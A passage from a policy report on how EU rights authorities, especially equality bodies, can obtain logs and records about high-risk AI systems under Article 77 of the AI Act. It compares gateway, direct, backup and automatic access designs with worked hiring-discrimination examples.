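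A missing version number also makes bias harder to detect. Suppose the welfare software's provider fixed the bias halfway through the year. An investigator who couldn't separate the records by version would see a gap of 2.5 points over the whole year instead of 5, and would need about 2,500 people per group to confirm it.

Short retention periods cause a similar problem. If the agency handles claims from 60 entitled people born abroad each month, the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs covers 360 people, about half of the 686 needed. Comparing them with four times as many people born in the country would lower the number needed to about 410, which is still more than 360. The agency probably keeps its decisions for longer, but without the logs it may be unclear which version of the software made them. Retention periods for systems that process few cases should therefore depend on how long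 it takes to collect a large enough sample.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The exact text a model received may vanish as soon as it has answered, unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer. An outside regulator may therefore arrive too late to recover the text and lack access to the weights and data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, timestamped record that links each output to the version and settings that produced it. They haven't tested their approach on real investigations, but Facchini independently recommends a version record for every response.

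### When nobody can analyse the file

Many of the bodies that will receive this evidence have nobody to analyse it. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties surveyed Ireland's nine rights authorities before Article 77 applied, and none of the seven that replied had received resources for the new role. According to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*, the council believed only the data protection authority had the necessary expertise. The Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non discrimination by equality bodies* describes the organisation's project to give the equality bodies of Belgium, Finland and Portugal the tools to detect discrimination by AI.

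The agencies that overseers rely on for evidence may also be short of staff. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, across six units with different jobs, and member states were still deciding how many people their market surveillance authorities would have. Expertise elsewhere in government helps only if an agency asks for it, and N'dure reports that New York's enforcement agency did not use the city's own technical experts.

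AI tools may make up for some of the shortage. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gave 71 human auditors an AI assistant that suggested ways to make a generative model fail. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But 35 of the 71 found no failures with or without the assistant, so an agency that hired one auditor and bought the software could easily still find nothing.

The skills needed vary widely between harms. Looking for hidden behaviour in a language model takes specialists, and governments struggle to compete with AI companies for them. To check the welfare software, the equality body mainly needs caseworkers who can judge whether a claim was valid, and one analyst who can join the log to the case files and calculate two rates. It could hire or borrow that analyst fairly cheaply.

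## Which legal access rights does an AI oversight body need?

The equality body needs the retail chain's records before an analyst can compare two interview rates. A law could let the body obtain them in four main ways, and the same request would proceed quite differently under each.

Suppose the chain rejected the first of the nine complainants on 1 March 2028, and the ninth complaint reached the equality body on 1 June. If the companies keep their logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum, they may start deleting the relevant entries on 1 September, which leaves the equality body 92 days to obtain them.

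If every oversight body had direct access, the equality body could write to the software firm and the chain on 1 June, give them 30 days to respond, and have the records by 1 July.

A gateway could also have deadlines. The market surveillance authority might have a week to forward the request or refuse it with written reasons, the companies 30 days to answer, and the authority another week to pass everything on. The records would then arrive by 15 July.

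Another design adds backup access to this gateway. If the authority refuses or misses a deadline, the equality body may request the records from the companies directly. Even if the authority sent nothing for the full 44 days, the records would arrive by 14 August, before the logs started to disappear.

With automatic copying, the equality body would get every register entry and incident report without anyone having to request them, much as Washington and Colorado get copies of merger filings. It would have known about the software since its release. But it would not have the interview rates, and it would have no incident reports about the software because nobody has reported an incident.

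| Design | Speed | Completeness | Independence | Secrecy | Burden on firms | Burden on small authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access for every body | 30 days | Whatever the company sends | High | Weakest, with the most copies | Highest | High; they must know what to ask for |
| Gateway with duty to grant, deadline and written reasons | 44 days | Depends on the gatekeeper | Low | Strong | Low | Low |
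| Gateway with backup access | 44 days, or 74 at worst | Better when the gatekeeper visibly fails | Fairly high | Fairly strong | Low in most cases | Low in most cases |
| Automatic copying | Immediate | Only what companies must report | High | Depends on the contents | Very low | Moderate; somebody must read it all |

The current Article 77 is closest to the gateway with a duty to grant. However, it doesn't require written reasons, and it sets no fixed deadlines, so the equality body can't tell when the authority is late.

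Backup access looks like the best choice for this request. In the earlier invented calculation, a skilled gatekeeper granted 80% of requests, and the arrangement detected 27 of every 100 harmful systems. If the equality body could go directly to the companies after each refusal, the chance of detection would be

$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5) \approx 0.33$$

The first figure is the chance that the equality body makes a request, and the second is the chance that the companies reply in full. The first product in the brackets covers requests that the gatekeeper grants, relays completely and helps to interpret. The second product covers requests that the gatekeeper refuses, where the equality body reads the file without help and recognises the harm half the time.

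Backup access improves detection much more when the gatekeeper's own record is at stake. If the gatekeeper grants only 35% of requests in those cases, backup access raises detection from 12% to 29%. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the equality body always uses its power, whereas the FDIC left its strongest powers unused at Washington Mutual. Backup access also doesn't help when a file arrives with pages missing, unless the equality body notices.

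A duty to grant requests could do nearly as well on average. If it raised the share of requests granted from 80% to 95%, detection would reach 32% without any backup. But someone would have to enforce the duty, and an official with something to hide would have the most reason to defy it.

### Objections from firms and authorities

A software firm could fairly object to direct access because it would have to answer the same question several times and trust every recipient with its trade secrets. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General thought the FDIC had too little access to Washington Mutual, but even they accepted that the FDIC's needs had to be balanced against the burden on the bank. With backup access, the firm in the calculation would get a direct request in only one case out of five. A law could reduce the burden further by requiring an oversight body to check first whether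 the gatekeeper already holds the document.

A gateway moves some of this work to the gatekeeper. If nine rights authorities each sent it 20 requests a year, and each request took two working days, the gatekeeper would need more than one and a half full-time staff to handle them. A government that set a strict deadline without paying for those staff would probably cause more refusals. Direct access spares the gatekeeper this work, an advantage that supporters of central coordination tend to leave out.

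When several bodies have overlapping mandates, they can also all fail to act. IHREC warned of duplicate requests but also of "inaction and delay" where a problem falls within more than one mandate. The hiring case could interest an equality body, a data protection authority and a labour inspectorate, and each might assume that another had written to the company. IHREC's proposed national gateway for notices would let them see who had taken up the case.

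Secrecy is a better reason for a gateway when the police or immigration authorities use the system, but the gatekeeper need not be a product regulator. Under Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the market surveillance authority for most of these systems must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including independence. Where a country chooses its data protection authority, a body with experience of fundamental rights can read the file. An equality body would still have to ask that authority for access, and might reasonably want one or two of its own staff to get security clearance.

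### What should open backup access?

A backup power is useful only if the second authority can meet the condition for using it. That condition should not be that the gatekeeper considers the system risky. Suppose 100 hiring systems discriminate, and the gatekeeper has correctly marked 80 as risky and wrongly marked 20 as safe. Under that condition, the equality body would get only the files on the 80, although a second opinion could add most on the other 20.

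The FDIC faced a condition of this kind at Washington Mutual. BaFin could take over the Wirecard examination only if it had "substantial doubts" about work it had little access to. The AI Act sets a milder condition, under which companies' duty to cooperate with rights authorities begins only when the market surveillance authority decides to open an evaluation.

It would be better to use conditions that both authorities can check without agreeing about the risk:

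- the gatekeeper has refused the request or missed a deadline;
- the gatekeeper has already examined the system and found no problem;
- the file lacks an item on a published list.

IHREC has suggested many of the criteria for deciding when documents are insufficient and a test is justified. They include error rates, where the data came from, how representative the data were, and what the provider had found since release. IHREC would also count a file as insufficient if the rights authority had asked for accessible documents and got something its staff could not use. An equality body can check a file against these criteria even if nobody there understands the software.

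Low thresholds encourage speculative requests. The law could reasonably require an equality body to name the system, describe its concern in a paragraph and explain how the records relate to its mandate. A request based on the nine complaints would meet that test, but one based on a general suspicion of software would not.

### Eight rights and their costs

An oversight body has to **know which systems exist** before it can request evidence about them. The Commission proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers have classified as not high-risk. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European data protection authorities replied that the savings were marginal and that abolition would slow the work of both market surveillance and rights authorities. The final law kept registration but shortened the entries.

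During the negotiations, EDRi's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) objected that Parliament and the Council both wanted to leave out the list of countries where a provider sells its system. That list may be the most useful part of the entry for an equality body in Portugal, and collecting it would take almost no effort because the provider already has the information.

Rejected applicants can help a little. Article 86 of the Act lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk AI system played in it. If all nine complainants asked the chain for this explanation, the equality body would at least learn whether the same software had assessed them all.

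**Receiving alerts without asking** guards against a gatekeeper that knows about a problem and tells nobody. IHREC proposed alerts on the same day or the next working day, a short follow-up once more is known, and fixed time limits for less urgent notices. It also proposed early "no prejudice" referrals, which would let a market surveillance authority pass on a sign of trouble without committing itself to an investigation. Without that wording, an official may keep a weak suspicion private because sharing it could look like an accusation.

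The burden of sharing alerts is mostly reading time. If a country had 200 alerts a year and each took half an hour to read, nine bodies would spend a total of 900 hours reading them all. Sending each alert to only the two most relevant bodies would reduce that to 200 hours, but whoever picked the two could pick wrongly. The other seven could get a one-line notice and ask for the full report if it interested them, which would take perhaps 50 more hours.

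Most of the argument over Article 77 concerns the right to **demand records**. This right prevents two failures: a gatekeeper that doesn't pass on a file, and a file that never contained the answer. To prevent the second, the right has to cover the chain's ordinary personnel records as well as the documents that the AI Act requires.

An oversight body also needs the power to penalise companies that withhold evidence. The AI Office can start with a simple request, which a company may ignore but must not answer misleadingly, and then make a binding decision. If the company still doesn't comply, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a software firm with a turnover of €7.3 million a year, that is at most €1,000 a day. An equality body could use the same two steps, although a small one would need legal help with the binding decision.

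**Ordering preservation** stops evidence from disappearing while authorities argue about who may see it. The AI Office has this power, but Article 77 does not give it to rights authorities. It is among the least burdensome rights on the list, because keeping a log reveals no trade secrets and a log of 2,000 applications takes up very little space. The main drawback is for privacy, since the company keeps people's data for longer. A preservation notice could therefore lapse after three months unless the authority renewed it.

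It might be simpler and even more effective to have the duty to preserve start automatically when a company learns that any authority has requested its records.

**Commissioning or joining tests** helps when the answer can't be found in documents. Rights authorities can already ask a market surveillance authority for a test, and IHREC wanted maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks. Tests require skilled staff and, depending on the system, expensive access to the model. The Act provides for EU testing centres that can give independent technical advice, but only to the Commission, the AI Board and market surveillance authorities. Letting rights authorities consult them too would be a modest change.

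Equality bodies in some countries can also use situation testing, in which investigators send an employer matched applications that differ in one characteristic. They can do this without anyone having to grant them access to evidence. But telling a 4% interview rate from a 12% one could take around 180 pairs, or 360 applications. The chain receives only 2,000 real applications a year, so its recruiters would spend a lot of time on fictitious ones and might notice the test.

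**Questioning staff** can reveal what a company never wrote down. If the software firm never tested for age, an engineer could explain whether the omission was deliberate. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman's office relied on written replies that left out crucial legal advice. The AI Office can order companies to explain their systems, and some equality bodies can hear witnesses. Interviews cost more than document requests, because employees may need lawyers and the authority needs skilled interviewers.

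**Reusing evidence under another law** saves an authority from collecting the same records twice. If an equality body can read a log under the AI Act but can't show it to a discrimination tribunal, it can do little about the harm it has detected. However, companies may become less candid if the evidence they provide can be reused. EU competition law compromises by allowing some material to serve as a lead but not as proof, but this would help only an authority that can demand the records itself.

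Rights authorities most obviously lack the right to **appeal a refusal**. Companies can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a binding demand from the AI Office, but Article 77 contains no appeal for an equality body whose request fails. National law may allow one agency to take another to court, but if a judgment took a year, logs kept for six months would already be gone. The equality body therefore also needs an order to preserve the logs or a way to get them without going through the other agency.

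Written reasons would make an appeal possible, and they should cover partial refusals too. If the gatekeeper had to list each document it withheld, with its date and a short description, the equality body could see that an appendix on career gaps was missing from a 400-page file. The list would take an official perhaps an hour or two per file, and it is the only safeguard here aimed directly at stopping the gatekeeper from withholding documents without saying so.

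### What the equality-body directives add

EU law already requires much of this for discrimination cases, though not through the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) sets minimum standards for equality bodies and covers age discrimination at work. A companion law, Directive 2024/1500, does the same for equality between women and men in employment. Article 8 of the first directive requires countries to let equality bodies conduct inquiries and to give them "effective rights to access information and documents" needed to establish whether discrimination occurred.

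If a country wrote this fully into its law, its equality body could probably ask the retail chain for applicants' ages and results without going through the market surveillance authority. The amended Article 77 would not prevent this, because it leaves powers under other laws intact. The equality body in the example has no such power, so its country has either failed to implement the directive or used an exception.

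The directive makes a large exception by letting a country give the inquiry powers to another competent body, such as a labour inspectorate. That body must tell the equality body the results on request, but only after finishing its inquiry. The directive mentions only "information about the results", not the underlying records. A government could therefore comply with the directive by making the equality body depend on another agency for its evidence.

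Article 8 also sets no deadline for companies and includes no power to preserve records. It doesn't specify whose documents it covers, so a national law might cover the employer's but not its software supplier's. Countries may also suspend an inquiry while a court hears the same case, so a lawsuit by one applicant could delay the search for a wider pattern. *Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024), a guide from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, encourages governments to go beyond the minimum.

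Most countries are late in meeting even the minimum requirements. Governments had until 19 June 2026 to put both directives into national law. In July the European Commission sent formal letters to 22 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully done so, according to its *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. The exceptions were Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden. The 22 countries had two months to reply. If they still fail to comply, the Commission can issue a formal opinion and then take them to the Court of Justice, where it may ask for financial penalties, as the disability network ENIL's *The EU takes legal action against Member States* explains.

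An equality body in a country that received a letter may still have some powers under older national laws. But a directive binds governments, and an equality body generally can't enforce one against a private company until national law gives it the power. An equality body in one of the 22 countries would still depend on Article 77 if older law gives it no investigative powers.

The directive should eventually produce evidence about gatekeeping. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026) requires countries to report whether equality bodies can demand documents, inspect premises, hear witnesses or ask a court to order disclosure. Equality bodies will also report how often they get the information they need and, where another body runs inquiries, how often it opens one at their request and shares its findings.

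These are close to the questions a researcher would ask, but the first answers aren't due until 19 June 2031. Equality bodies will choose from four options, from "most of the time" to "almost never", and the form has no field for how many days they waited. An equality body could start recording the dates of its own requests now, with very little effort.

### A minimum set of rights

Every body responsible for dealing with harm from AI systems needs to know which systems are in use in its country, receive relevant alerts, and get the records it needs by a fixed date. It also needs to be able to have records preserved. If a request is refused, it needs written reasons and a quick way to overcome the refusal. The body doesn't need technical staff or its own copy of every file for any of this. A gateway could provide all of it, as long as the body had backup access or a fast appeal.

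The other rights depend on what the body does. An equality body that brings cases or issues binding decisions needs the right to demand records directly, question witnesses and use AI Act documents as evidence. A children's ombudsman that mainly publishes recommendations could manage without the rights to demand records and question witnesses, though it would need permission to publish conclusions drawn from confidential files. Testing rights matter most to bodies that look for patterns across many people or for dangers that haven't yet caused harm. A data protection authority checking one person's file would seldom need them.

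The most useful single change to Article 77 would probably be a fixed deadline, in days, for replies, because appeals and backup access both need a date after which a slow reply counts as a failure. Countries don't have to wait for another amendment to set time limits. IHREC proposed national protocols with maximum response times, which a market surveillance authority and its country's rights authorities could agree on before the first high-risk files exist.
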